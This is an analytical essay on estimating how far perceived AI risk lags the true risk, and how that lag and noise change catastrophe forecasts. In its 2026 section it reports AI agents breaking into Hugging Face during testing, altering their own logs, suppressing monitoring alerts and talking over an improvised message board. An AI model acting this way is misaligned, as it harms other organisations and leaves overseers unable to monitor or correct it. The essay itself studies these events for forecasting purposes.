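Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from history systematically underestimate catastrophes that leave no observers, because nobody can record their own extinction. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have lived to see. If an event would certainly kill everyone, they wrote, people should have no confidence at all in estimates based on its past frequency.

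An invented example shows why this argument is appealing. Suppose a supervolcano has a 20% chance of erupting before each generation, and nine in ten eruptions end all life. If people survived for 100 generations, they would find that eruptions had come before only 2.4% of those generations on average, about one-eighth of the true rate.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. The survivors also know that they survived, which is far more likely if eruptions are rare. At a true rate of 20%, the chance of lasting 100 generations is about 2 in a billion. At a true rate of 2.4%, it is 11%. Survival therefore favours the lower rate, and this exactly cancels the distortion in the record. If $P$ is the chance of an eruption and $q$ the chance of surviving one, the probability of a particular history with $k$ survivable eruptions in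 $n$ generations is

$$(Pq)^k(1-P)^{n-k} = q^k \times P^k(1-P)^{n-k}$$

The factor $q^k$ is the same for every value of $P$, so it doesn't affect the comparison between rates. The rest is the formula for getting $k$ heads in $n$ coin tosses. With a long enough record, the survivors should believe the true rate is close to the one they observe.

Thomas's argument depends on whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher picked people who had already lived to 100. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Believers in the shadow treat humanity like the first group, but Thomas argues that humanity's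 survival is informative, like that of the second group.

To support this, Thomas imagines a Martian studying Earth's eruptions. The Martian would exist whatever happened on Earth, so the shadow can't affect its estimate. Thomas argues that the Martian and the survivors should still reach the same conclusion from the same record.

The dispute affects the earlier 10% example if the disaster would kill everyone. On a strict reading of the anthropic shadow, quiet months could never lower the 10%, because nobody would have survived to observe a disaster. On Thomas's view, two quiet years lower it to 1.5%, just as they would for a disaster with survivors.

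## How could the lag and noise be estimated?

Forecasters can measure parts of the lag from dated incidents, repeated polls and revised forecasts, but no existing data can determine how far perceived AI risk trails the true risk. This is because AI incidents are few and because of a problem with *identifiability*, which is whether the available data could determine a parameter's value if the model were correct.

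Steady growth in a hazard makes it especially hard to tell lag from bias, as with the slow and insensitive testers earlier. If the hazard doubles every 7 months, perceived risk is 25% of the true value with a 14-month lag, with a bias factor of one quarter, or with a 7-month lag combined with a bias factor of one half. More years of the same data wouldn't help, because these explanations lead to different perceived risks only when the growth rate changes. If the hazard levelled off, then 14 months later perceived risk would be 100% of the true value with the lag alone, 25% with the bias alone and 50% with the combination.

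### Recovering known answers from artificial epidemics

Epidemiologists have tested how much data it takes to estimate a lag in perception. *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* (Osi and Ghaffarzadegan, 2024) uses SEIRb, the COVID-19 model in which caution follows a lagged perception of the death rate. The researchers chose the model's parameters, generated artificial epidemics, and then tried to estimate the parameters from the artificial data. They could check these estimates against the values they had chosen, which isn't possible with a real epidemic because its true parameters are unknown.

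They added a random disturbance to transmission to represent things like weather and holiday travel. They then simulated 100 epidemics with the same parameters but different random seeds. They fitted the model to the first 60 days of each epidemic, the first 120 (just after the first wave) and the first 365. Each fit estimated how infectious the disease was, how strongly people reacted to deaths, and the observation lag, which is how long people took to perceive the risk.

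The estimates of infectiousness were close to the truth at every stage, but at 60 days the estimates of the two behavioural parameters were biased and varied widely between epidemics, even though the model was correct and the death counts were exact. The behavioural estimates improved once the data covered a full wave. Before that, people had barely reacted, so the data contained almost no information about how they react. A forecaster would have had no warning that the estimates were poor, because the models still reproduced the first 60 days of deaths accurately.

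Osi and Ghaffarzadegan then repeated the exercise twice, once fitting SEIRb to data on people's contacts as well as deaths, and once using SEIR, a standard model without a behavioural response. The table shows the error in projecting deaths over the following year, with SEIRb's 60-day error set to 100.

| Data used for the fit | SEIRb, deaths only | SEIRb, deaths and contacts | SEIR, deaths only |
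|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 100 | 92 | 89 |
| 120 days | 64 | 21 | 193 |
| 365 days | 18 | 18 | 64 |

The model without behaviour did best with 60 days of data, probably because it had only one number to estimate, but it did worst by far with 120 days. This gives some support to leaving perception out while data are scarce, but a forecaster who trusted the early success could keep using the wrong model for too long.

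Data on behaviour helped projections most at 120 days, cutting the error by two-thirds. At 60 days the data made the behavioural estimates more accurate, though still far from the true values, and by 365 days they added nothing. Even small samples of contact data from the first wave helped considerably.

The researchers also tried perception delays from 20 to 200 days. A longer delay made the first wave longer, so accurate estimates always took about one full wave of data, however many days the wave lasted.

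AI hasn't yet gone through a full wave, in which danger rises, people become alarmed and act, and the danger then falls or at least stops growing. AI forecasters also have no equivalent of the exact death counts. A model of perceived AI risk could therefore reproduce the events of 2026 and still have its lag badly wrong. The result on contact data is more encouraging because it suggests that even modest records of what people believe and do could be valuable if somebody starts collecting them now.

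Undetected events add another unknown. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (Ward, Deardon and Schmidt, 2025) models epidemics in which officials detect only some infections and people react to reported cases and deaths. The data couldn't determine the share of infections detected, so the researchers had to supply it. In their simulations, they assumed it was 25%, give or take less than one percentage point. Nobody knows the detected share of AI incidents with anything near that precision.

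Ward and colleagues also couldn't estimate people's reactions to cases, hospital admissions and deaths together, because the three were too closely correlated. They kept cases and deaths, which are furthest apart in the course of the disease. AI forecasters would have the same difficulty estimating reactions to news stories, database entries and official statements about the same incident.

Even a good estimate of how people react to risk can go out of date. *Unraveling the role of adapting risk perception during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Heinlein and De Domenico, 2023) compared reported cases with phone-location data from nine European countries between March and December 2020. In the spring, a few dozen cases were enough to keep people at home, but by the end of the year it took far more. The paper's model multiplies the number of cases by $(t+1)^a$, where $t$ is the day and $a$ is negative.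 If $a$ were −0.5 (an invented value), a given number of cases would carry a tenth as much weight on day 99 as on day 0. If people get used to AI incidents in this way, a model fitted to the first alarming ones will overstate the response to later ones.

### Dates in incident databases

Incident databases can show how long news of an AI incident takes to come out. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists what the AI Incident Database records, including when each incident happened, when each news report came out, and when somebody submitted that report to the database. Everybody faces the delay between an incident and the news report, but only people who rely on the database are affected by the further delay before somebody submits the report.

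The reporting delay varies widely with the type of harm. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving cars. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the median delay since 2021 was one day. Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the difference. The curve they fitted to the car delays has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for most of the 170-day average. Even so, a forecaster couldn't use one figure for both types, and news of a stolen AI model might take longer to emerge than either.

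Recent incidents make delays look shorter than they are, because the slow reports haven't arrived yet. Suppose incidents happen at a steady rate and reporting delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 months. Someone looking only at the past year's incidents would find 37% of them, with an average delay of 3.4 months. Abraham and colleagues correct for this with *nowcasting*, which uses past delays to estimate how many recent incidents haven't been reported yet.

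Nowcasting can't recover incidents that never reach the database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats database counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because people under-report incidents. Self-driving cars are a rare case where the counts can be checked, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues found that the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. Delay therefore explains little of the mismatch, so a forecaster who corrected only for delay would still have a very poor measure of collisions.

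Counts also need a measure of how much people use the technology. Deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but after Abraham and colleagues adjusted for media attention and the spread of deepfake software, the shift appeared in March 2022. Someone watching only the raw count would have noticed it about a year late. The adjustment is rough, because they measured the software's spread by how many users bookmarked it on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

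California's lawsuit against OpenAI offers a clue to the share of incidents that the public sees. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public saw at most about a third. In the earlier invented example, where the third observed incident is the trigger, seeing only a third of incidents would move the trigger from month 20 to about month 30. The one-third estimate rests on an allegation about one company, and it leaves out any incidents that OpenAI itself missed.

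### Repeated polls

A poll that asked the same question every month would measure the public's perceived risk directly, but sampling error could hide a response for months. If about half of 1,000 people say they are worried about AI, a change between two such polls has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Suppose an incident eventually raises the true figure by 8 points, and opinion follows with a 6-month lag, closing about 15% of the remaining gap each month. The figure would rise by 1.2 points after one month and 3.1 after three, and the rise would take nearly five months to exceed the margin of error. A pollster might conclude that the public took five months to notice, although opinion had started moving at once. Interviewing the same people each time would help, because differences between samples would no longer add to the error.

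Heinlein and De Domenico give several reasons for using phone data instead of surveys. COVID-19 surveys often missed the first weeks of the pandemic, their questions changed over time, and people's stated intentions didn't fully predict what they did. AI polls have the same weaknesses. Asking people how worried they are also doesn't give a hazard rate, so a forecaster would do better to ask how likely they think a specific event is within a specific period. A poll of the public can't show what company executives or ministers believe, so a forecaster would have to infer their beliefs from their actions, such as delaying a release or opening an investigation.

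### Forecast errors and revisions

Economists can estimate the gain (the share of each surprise that people build into their next estimate) from published forecasts. If forecasters build in too little of the news, their average forecast moves in the right direction but stops short. An upward revision then predicts that the outcome will be higher still. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned this into a regression:

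$$x - F_t = c + b\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + \text{error}$$

Here $x$ is the outcome, $F_t$ is the average forecast of it at time $t$, and $F_{t-1}$ is the previous average forecast of the same outcome.

The slope $b$ reveals the gain. Take the simplest case, in which each forecaster sees the current value $x$ plus some private noise and has a gain of $K$. If the private noise averages out across the group, then

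$$F_t = Kx + (1-K)F_{t-1}$$

and rearranging gives

$$x - F_t = \frac{1-K}{K}\,(F_t - F_{t-1})$$

The slope is $b = (1-K)/K$, where $K$ is the gain, so $K = 1/(1+b)$. The average age of the forecasters' information also equals $b$, so the slope estimates the lag in units of the time between forecasts.

For professional forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of 1.23. With that slope, if forecasters raised their average forecast from 2% to 3%, inflation would typically come in at about 4.2%. That slope implies a gain of about 0.45 a quarter and a lag of 3.7 months. But even with four decades of quarterly data, the slope's 95% range runs from 0.25 to 2.21, which allows gains from 0.80 down to 0.31 and lags from about three weeks to nearly seven months.

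A different method gave longer lags. In *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008), the same economists tracked forecasts after shocks to the economy and found that errors took six months to a year to halve. For a stock, this would mean an average lag of 9 to 17 months.

The regression needs outcomes because it uses forecast errors. Inflation figures come out regularly, but nobody can calculate the error in a forecast of extinction by 2100 while the question is open. AI forecasters could use questions that resolve within months, such as next quarter's best score on a benchmark. The gain estimated from those questions might not carry over to catastrophic risk, though. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that the gain varied between economic variables, partly according to how noisy and persistent each was.

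A related test uses forecast revisions, so researchers don't have to wait for outcomes. If forecasters include only part of the news in this quarter's forecast, some of the rest will follow next quarter, so one revision predicts the next with a slope of $1-K$. At a gain of 0.45, a 4-point rise in the average forecast would be followed, on average, by another rise of 2.2 points. Researchers could apply this test today to questions about 2100 if they surveyed the same panel often enough. Distinguishing a gain of 0.5 from a gain of 1 would take about 16 revisions, or four years of quarterly surveys. McCaslin and colleagues resurveyed seven superforecasters, which provides one revision per person.

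Both regressions work badly when forecasters share the same noise, as people who read the same AI test results do. For example, a single government that weighs noisy evidence as well as possible, with the gain of 0.27 from the earlier example, makes unpredictable errors, because otherwise it could improve its forecasts. Both regressions would therefore give a slope of zero, which wrongly implies a gain of 1. Shared noise also lowers the slope for a group, making the forecasters look more responsive than they are. Coibion and Gorodnichenko checked for this statistically and reached nearly identical conclusions about inflation, but AI experts may share more of their evidence than inflation forecasters do.

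Reputation can cause the opposite error. Forecasters who have already changed their minds may revise their forecasts slowly to seem consistent, which produces the same positive slope as slow learning. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that reputation explains their result, because they found similar results for consumers and financial markets. AI experts who have taken strong public positions may have more reason to revise slowly.

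The gain also changes over time. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that forecasters absorbed the news of the September 11 attacks with no important delay. They also found that forecasters became more responsive during recessions and less responsive as the US economy grew calmer after the mid-1980s. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, an essay on later work with the economist Roman Frydman, concludes that they do not. A gain measured in quiet years could therefore be much too low for the months after an AI disaster.

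### Estimating the noise

The noise is harder to estimate than the lag. In the earlier example of quarterly readings, an average of 48% of each jump would reverse the next quarter, and the best gain was 0.27. If the drift and the noise had equal variances instead, 33% would reverse, and the best gain would be 0.62. With five years of readings, the estimated share that reverses would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points, which is too large to tell these cases apart. Telling them apart reliably would take 25 to 35 years of readings.

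Having several assessors independently judge the same AI system each quarter would be much faster than waiting to see which jumps reverse. The spread of their estimates would measure the noise, but not any bias they share.

### Responses in 2026

Dated events in 2026 give more direct evidence about AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the main attack to 8–13 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and on 17 July OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

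That makes the company's lag 12 days from the start of the attack, but there were earlier signals. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. An internal team had seen an agent using the board about a month earlier. The lag is 23 days from the June alert and nearly eight weeks from the first sighting, so the estimate depends on which signal the forecaster starts from.

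The logs behind such dates may also be unreliable. Forlini reports that the agents altered records of their own actions. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that OpenAI later found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report, after three researchers had spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

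OpenAI had already restricted itself by then. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company's largest planned training runs of one kind remained on hold after the pause. OpenAI also aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This lag would be very short, but it excludes the time before detection and depends on staff taking the alert seriously, which they didn't do on 27 June.

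It is unclear whether OpenAI paused because of the break-in or a test result, so a forecaster could count the pause as a response to either. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. It had also rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required it to pause development at that level.

Officials moved more slowly. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) covered a letter from 15 state attorneys general, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied. Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο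 ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reported that formal investigations were likely. Two days later, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the European Commission was still assessing the companies' answers.

Two other responses in 2026 have no clear link to the break-in. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests.

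| Date in 2026 | Response | Days since OpenAI's admission on 21 July | Directly limited AI development or release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US export controls on two Anthropic models, until 1 July | – | yes |
| 4 August | news of the letter from 15 state attorneys general | 14 | no |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its training pause | 28 | yes |
| 24 August | Alabama announces its subpoena | 34 | no |
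| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their reports | 36 | no |
| 28 September | news that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | link unclear | yes |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | 71 | no |
| 17 October | news of the EU inquiry | 88 | no |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 | not yet |
| 4 December | news of planned EU investigations | 136 | no |

These gaps run from public disclosure to a visible act, so they combine the time officials took to understand the incident with the time they took to decide. They don't include the implementation lag, which starts after the act. That lag was close to zero for OpenAI's pause, if pausing reduced risk at all. For California's lawsuit it is still running, because the judge hasn't yet ruled on the state's request for changes. Most of the other responses gathered information, which may shorten the next observation lag but doesn't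 itself make AI safer.

The table also leaves out incidents that drew no response. Suppose ten incidents happened a year ago. Four drew responses, after 1, 2, 3 and 4 months, and six have drawn none. Averaging only the four lags gives 2.5 months. A better estimate adds up the waiting time for all ten incidents, which is 82 months, and divides it by the four responses to get about 20 months. This assumes that every incident has the same chance of a response each month, but some will never get one. *From Incidents to Insights* includes counts of incidents with and without a response from the companies involved, so a forecaster could make this correction with real data. The July break-in was unusually dramatic, so its lags are probably shorter than average.

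### Ranges for a forecast

The table below separates what each source can support from guesses about AI. Any claim in the last column that goes beyond the evidence is based on judgement alone.

| Quantity | Evidence | Range from the evidence | Guess for a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from incident to company awareness | Hugging Face, Medicare and visa incidents | 12 days to 5 months | up to 12 months |
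| Time from incident to news report | AI Incident Database | 1 day (deepfake median) to 6 months (car average) | up to 12 months |
| Share of incidents the public sees | California's complaint | at most a third, for one company | 10–50% |
| Gain per quarter | US inflation forecasts | 0.31 to 0.80 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Time from public disclosure to decision | responses to the July break-in | 4 weeks (company) to 4 months (lawsuit) | 1 month to several years |
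| Implementation lag | OpenAI's pause; New York's RAISE Act | almost none to at least a year | 0 to 24 months |
| Noise in perceived risk | none | none | typical error of a factor of 1.5 to 4 |
| Bias factor $b$ | none | none | 0.25 to 2 |

A company's total observation lag includes the time it takes to learn of an incident and then revise its estimate of the risk. Average lags can be added, so the first and fourth rows give a total of about 1 to 12 months based on the evidence, or up to 24 months if the guesses are included. The evidence on revision comes from professional economists forecasting a familiar number, and company executives judging a new kind of danger may well be slower. As in the Medicare case, the full lag is longer still, because the true risk changed before the incident. None of these sources can show how much earlier it changed.

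## How much do a forecast's conclusions depend on lag and noise?

Lag and noise can change a forecast several-fold if danger grows quickly and people can stop it once they act. In the running example, the chance of a catastrophe before action takes effect can rise from under 2% to 12% because of observation lag alone. But if the response would be weak, or come on the same date whatever people saw, lag and noise make little difference to the forecast.

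### Completing the running example

In the invented example, decision-makers act when perceived hazard reaches 0.1% a month, and their action takes 6 months to work. We can calculate the chance of catastrophe if we assume that the action then ends the hazard completely and that the hazard was negligible when it began to grow.

A hazard that grows at a steady rate $g$ adds up to its final monthly value divided by $g$. The total risk is therefore the same as if the final hazard had lasted 10.1 months (for 7-month doubling) or 5.8 months (for 4-month doubling). The cumulative hazard before action works is

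$$H = \frac{0.1\% \times F \times e^{6g}}{g}$$

and the chance of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. The lag factor $F$ is how far true hazard exceeds perceived hazard. As derived earlier, it is 1 with no observation lag, $1+gT$ for a stock and $e^{gT}$ for a fixed delay.

| Observation lag | Chance of catastrophe, 7-month doubling | Chance of catastrophe, 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1.6% |
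| 3-month stock | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 3-month fixed delay | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 12-month stock | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Two 6-month stocks in a row | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| 12-month fixed delay | 5.8% | 12.2% |

With no observation lag, faster growth is slightly safer, because the hazard reaches the trigger sooner. Lags longer than about two months reverse this.

The form of the delay can matter as much as its length. When the doubling time is 4 months, lengthening a stock's lag from 3 months to 12 adds less than 2.5 percentage points, while replacing the 12-month stock with a 12-month fixed delay adds 7.3. A stock would need a 40-month lag to do as much harm as the 12-month fixed delay. If the lag is only 3 months, the choice between a stock and a fixed delay hardly matters.

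Decision-makers who can't shorten their lag could lower the trigger instead, since exposure is proportional to the trigger. With 4-month doubling and a 12-month fixed delay, the trigger would have to be 0.0125%, an eighth of the original. Like the correction for lag described earlier, this depends on a good estimate of growth.

### Lasting errors and fleeting ones

Suppose decision-makers also misjudge the hazard by a constant factor, and the forecaster doesn't know in which direction. If they see half the true hazard, it is twice as high when they act, so exposure doubles, whereas seeing twice the true hazard halves exposure. If these errors are equally likely, average exposure is 1.25 times what it would be with no error, even though the errors cancel on a logarithmic scale.

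If the error in the natural logarithm of the hazard follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, average exposure rises by a factor of

$$e^{s^2/2}$$

This factor is 1.28 for $s = 0.7$ (a typical misjudgement by a factor of two) and 3.1 for $s = 1.5$ (a typical misjudgement by a factor of 4.5). Multiplying the chance of catastrophe by the same factor works only while that chance is small, so the next table gives the correct averages.

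| Case | No lasting error | Typical factor of 2 | Typical factor of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-month doubling, no observation lag | 1.8% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 7-month doubling, 12-month stock | 3.9% | 4.9% | 9.2% |
| 4-month doubling, 12-month fixed delay | 12.2% | 14.7% | 22% |

In the bottom right case, multiplying 12.2% by 3.1 would give 38% instead of 22%. Most of the extra exposure comes from a few futures in which people badly underestimate the danger. Catastrophe is already close to certain in those futures, so further exposure can't make it much more likely.

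A lasting error can also raise the average risk more than a lag does. In the 7-month case, decision-makers who learn everything immediately but typically misjudge the hazard by a factor of 4.5 face a higher average risk than accurate decision-makers with a 12-month stock.

Errors could be larger still. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the worried group's 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 implies about 186 times the hazard of the sceptics' 0.12%. Even if the truth lay midway between them on a logarithmic scale, both groups would be wrong by a factor of about 14. If the hazard doubled every 7 months, sceptics who underestimated it by that much would act 26 months later than people who judged it correctly. Adding a 12-month stock would make the chance of catastrophe before their action worked 42%.

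Fleeting noise instead tends to make officials act early if they check often and respond to the first reading above the trigger, because each new reading is another chance for an error to push the estimate over it. Suppose they take a reading every month, with no observation lag and a fresh error that is typically a factor of two. If the true hazard doubles every 7 months, the median first alarm comes 7 months early, when the hazard is only half the trigger level. With quarterly readings, it comes about 3 months early.

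An alarm 7 months early would halve the chance of catastrophe to 0.9%, but early triggers also do harm. If the hazard levelled off at half the trigger level, monthly readings would still have an 88% chance of setting off a restriction within a year. People would lose the benefits of systems that were within the limit, and officials might dismiss the next alarm. A forecast that counts only catastrophes leaves out these harms, so it will make the noisiest monitoring look best. Acting on an average of three readings would cut the chance of a false alarm in any given month from 16% to 4%, but would add some lag.

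### When perception hardly matters

Seeing danger sooner reduces risk only slightly if the response is ineffective. With a 4-month doubling time, eliminating a 12-month fixed delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10.6 percentage points if action ends the hazard, but by at most 0.6 points if action removes only 5% of it. Forecasters who expect weak regulation can therefore leave decision-makers' perception out of their models with little loss of accuracy.

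Decision-makers' perception of the risk also stops mattering if the response will come regardless. Suppose a law already passed will end the hazard 12 months after the hazard reaches the trigger level. With a 4-month doubling time, the chance of catastrophe before then is 4.5%, and any fixed delay longer than 6 months gives the same result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of a government restricting a release at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. A few months of observation lag would make little difference if politics accounts for most of that six-year spread, but the lag is part of the spread if governments are waiting for evidence.

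A long implementation lag makes perception less important if the hazard is constant or if catastrophe is already very likely without an observation lag. If the hazard is constant, exposure is proportional to the total delay, so a 3-month observation lag adds only 5% to the exposure from a 60-month implementation lag. If the hazard is growing, the observation lag multiplies exposure by the same factor $F$ however long implementation takes. When the hazard doubles every 7 months and implementation takes 36 months, the chance of catastrophe is 30% with no observation lag and 69% with a fixed 12-month observation lag. When the hazard doubles every 4 months, the chance is already 95% with no observation lag, so better perception can't help much.

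Danger might also arrive in one jump. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that specific AI abilities are hard to predict and can seem to appear suddenly. If the hazard jumps from almost nothing to 5% a month and stays there, the chance of catastrophe during the 6 months before action takes effect is 26%, even with no observation lag. A 12-month stock raises this only to 27%, because the new hazard is so far above the trigger that perceived hazard reaches the trigger within about a week. A 12-month fixed delay raises it to 60%.

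If the hazard jumps to 50% a month, the chance is 98% even with no observation lag. People would have to act before the jump, without a signal that it was coming. Kolt and colleagues make the related argument that the case for strong intervention in a complex system can weaken over time, because measures based on fuller information may come too late to work. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which helps most before the disease has spread.

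### Changing more than one assumption

The most common way to test a model is to hold every input at its central value and change one at a time. In the running example, this would be badly misleading. A 3-month stock and 7-month doubling give a 2.3% chance of catastrophe. Changing to 4-month doubling adds 0.1 percentage points, changing to a fixed delay adds 0.1, and lengthening the lag to 12 months adds 1.6. Adding these effects together would give a 4.1% chance for all three changes, but the correct figure is 12.2%.

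Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, use geometry to show what tests miss when they change one input at a time. If a model has three inputs, its possible settings fill a cube. One-at-a-time tests start at the centre and move towards the faces, so they never reach the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. With ten inputs, all the tested points lie within a sphere that fills only 0.25% of the space. One-at-a-time tests are adequate for a linear model, where each input has the same effect whatever the others are. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that fewer than one model in ten was clearly linear, yet about a third of the papers used one-at-a-time tests.

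They also distinguish two kinds of analysis that modellers often confuse. *Uncertainty analysis* measures how uncertain a result is, and *sensitivity analysis* identifies which inputs are responsible. A forecaster can do the first by running the model many times with all inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, as EleutherAI did with its paths. The second requires dividing up the variation in the results among the inputs.

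*Variance-based analysis*, also called Sobol analysis after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, does this with two numbers for each input. If $Y$ is the result and $X_i$ is one input, the *first-order index* is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(E[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

An input's *first-order index* is the share of the variance in the forecast's output that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's true value. Its *total index* also includes every interaction between that input and the others. It is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned the true values of all the other inputs.

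The running example is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the lag is 3 or 12 months, the delay is modeled as a stock or as fixed, and the doubling time is 7 or 4 months, with both values of each input equally likely. The chance of catastrophe then averages 4.6% across the eight combinations.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the lag | 46% | 71% |
| Form of the delay | 15% | 37% |
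| Doubling time | 10% | 27% |

The first-order indices add up to about 70%, and interactions account for the rest. The doubling time looked unimportant in the one-at-a-time test because the starting lag was short, but it is involved in more than a quarter of the variance. A forecaster who could research only one of these inputs should choose the length of the lag. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen, so a wider range of doubling times would raise the index for doubling time.

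Larger models need many more runs. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) reports that estimating one input's sensitivity index to within 10% can take 10,000 runs. If a simulation draws incidents at random, the analysis also needs an index for the effect of chance. For this reason, Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues treat the starting number of the random number generator as another input in *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* (2021).

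Sobol analysis can also show that most of a model's parameters have little effect on its predictions. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues analysed CovidSim, an epidemic simulation with 940 parameters, and found that 19 of them dominated the variation in its predictions. According to *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, a summary from CWI, the Dutch research institute involved, three parameters accounted for half the variation. One was the delay before infected people isolated themselves, and another was how well social distancing worked. AI forecasts may differ, but lags and the strength of responses are sensible parameters to test early.

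### Correlated parameters and rival models

Standard Sobol analysis assumes that inputs are independent, but lag and growth may be correlated. Fast growth could outrun safety tests and lengthen the lag, or attract attention and shorten it. In the eight-case example, the average chance of catastrophe would rise from 4.6% to 5.5% if the 12-month lag always accompanied 4-month doubling, and fall to 3.7% if it always accompanied 7-month doubling. A forecaster who ignored the correlation would get the average wrong even with a correct range for every input.

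Correlation also arises when data can determine only a combination of parameters. For example, with steady 7-month doubling, a 14-month lag looks the same as a bias factor of one quarter. Either one multiplies exposure by 4, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which is right as long as growth continues. But drawing the lag and the bias independently would produce some runs with neither and some with both. The runs would then multiply exposure by 1, 4, 4 and 16, which average 6.25, although the data support only 4. The forecaster should instead draw pairs of values that together fit the data.

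Sobol indices become hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes an alternative from game theory. An input's *Shapley effect* is the extra variance it explains when added to the inputs before it, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs. As shares of the total variance, these effects are never negative and sum to 100%, even when inputs are correlated. In the independent version of the eight-case example, the length of the lag accounts for 58% of the variance, the form of the delay for 25%, and the doubling time for the rest.

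Varying a model's parameters cannot reveal a process that the model leaves out. Edeling and colleagues found that CovidSim described validation data poorly, and concluded that its structure and input scenarios needed to be studied along with its parameters. Gugole and colleagues likewise say that researchers can find errors in a model's structure only by comparing it with independent data or other models. For perceived AI risk, a forecaster could run the same inputs separately through a stock, a fixed delay, a filter that allows for a trend, and a trigger on observed incidents, then compare the results.

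Whether to model people's reactions is an important structural choice. In *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model*, the projected temperature rises for at least two centuries if the model leaves out people's adaptation to climate change. A modeller who varied only the physical parameters would miss how much the projection depends on people's behaviour.

The structure of a model can strongly affect an AI forecast. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that redesigning its model had moved its median date for full coding automation about three to five years later, and that the redesign had changed the team's views more than new evidence had. One of its forecasters then added about another year and a half to the model's median, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

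METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) compares that 33-parameter model with METR's own 8-parameter model. In the larger model, changing one parameter, which governs whether each doubling of AI's time horizon gets easier, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The smaller model doesn't use time horizons, so it doesn't need that parameter. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. The two models forecast somewhat different milestones and share several ideas, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent models would be. Neither model includes governments' reactions to risk.

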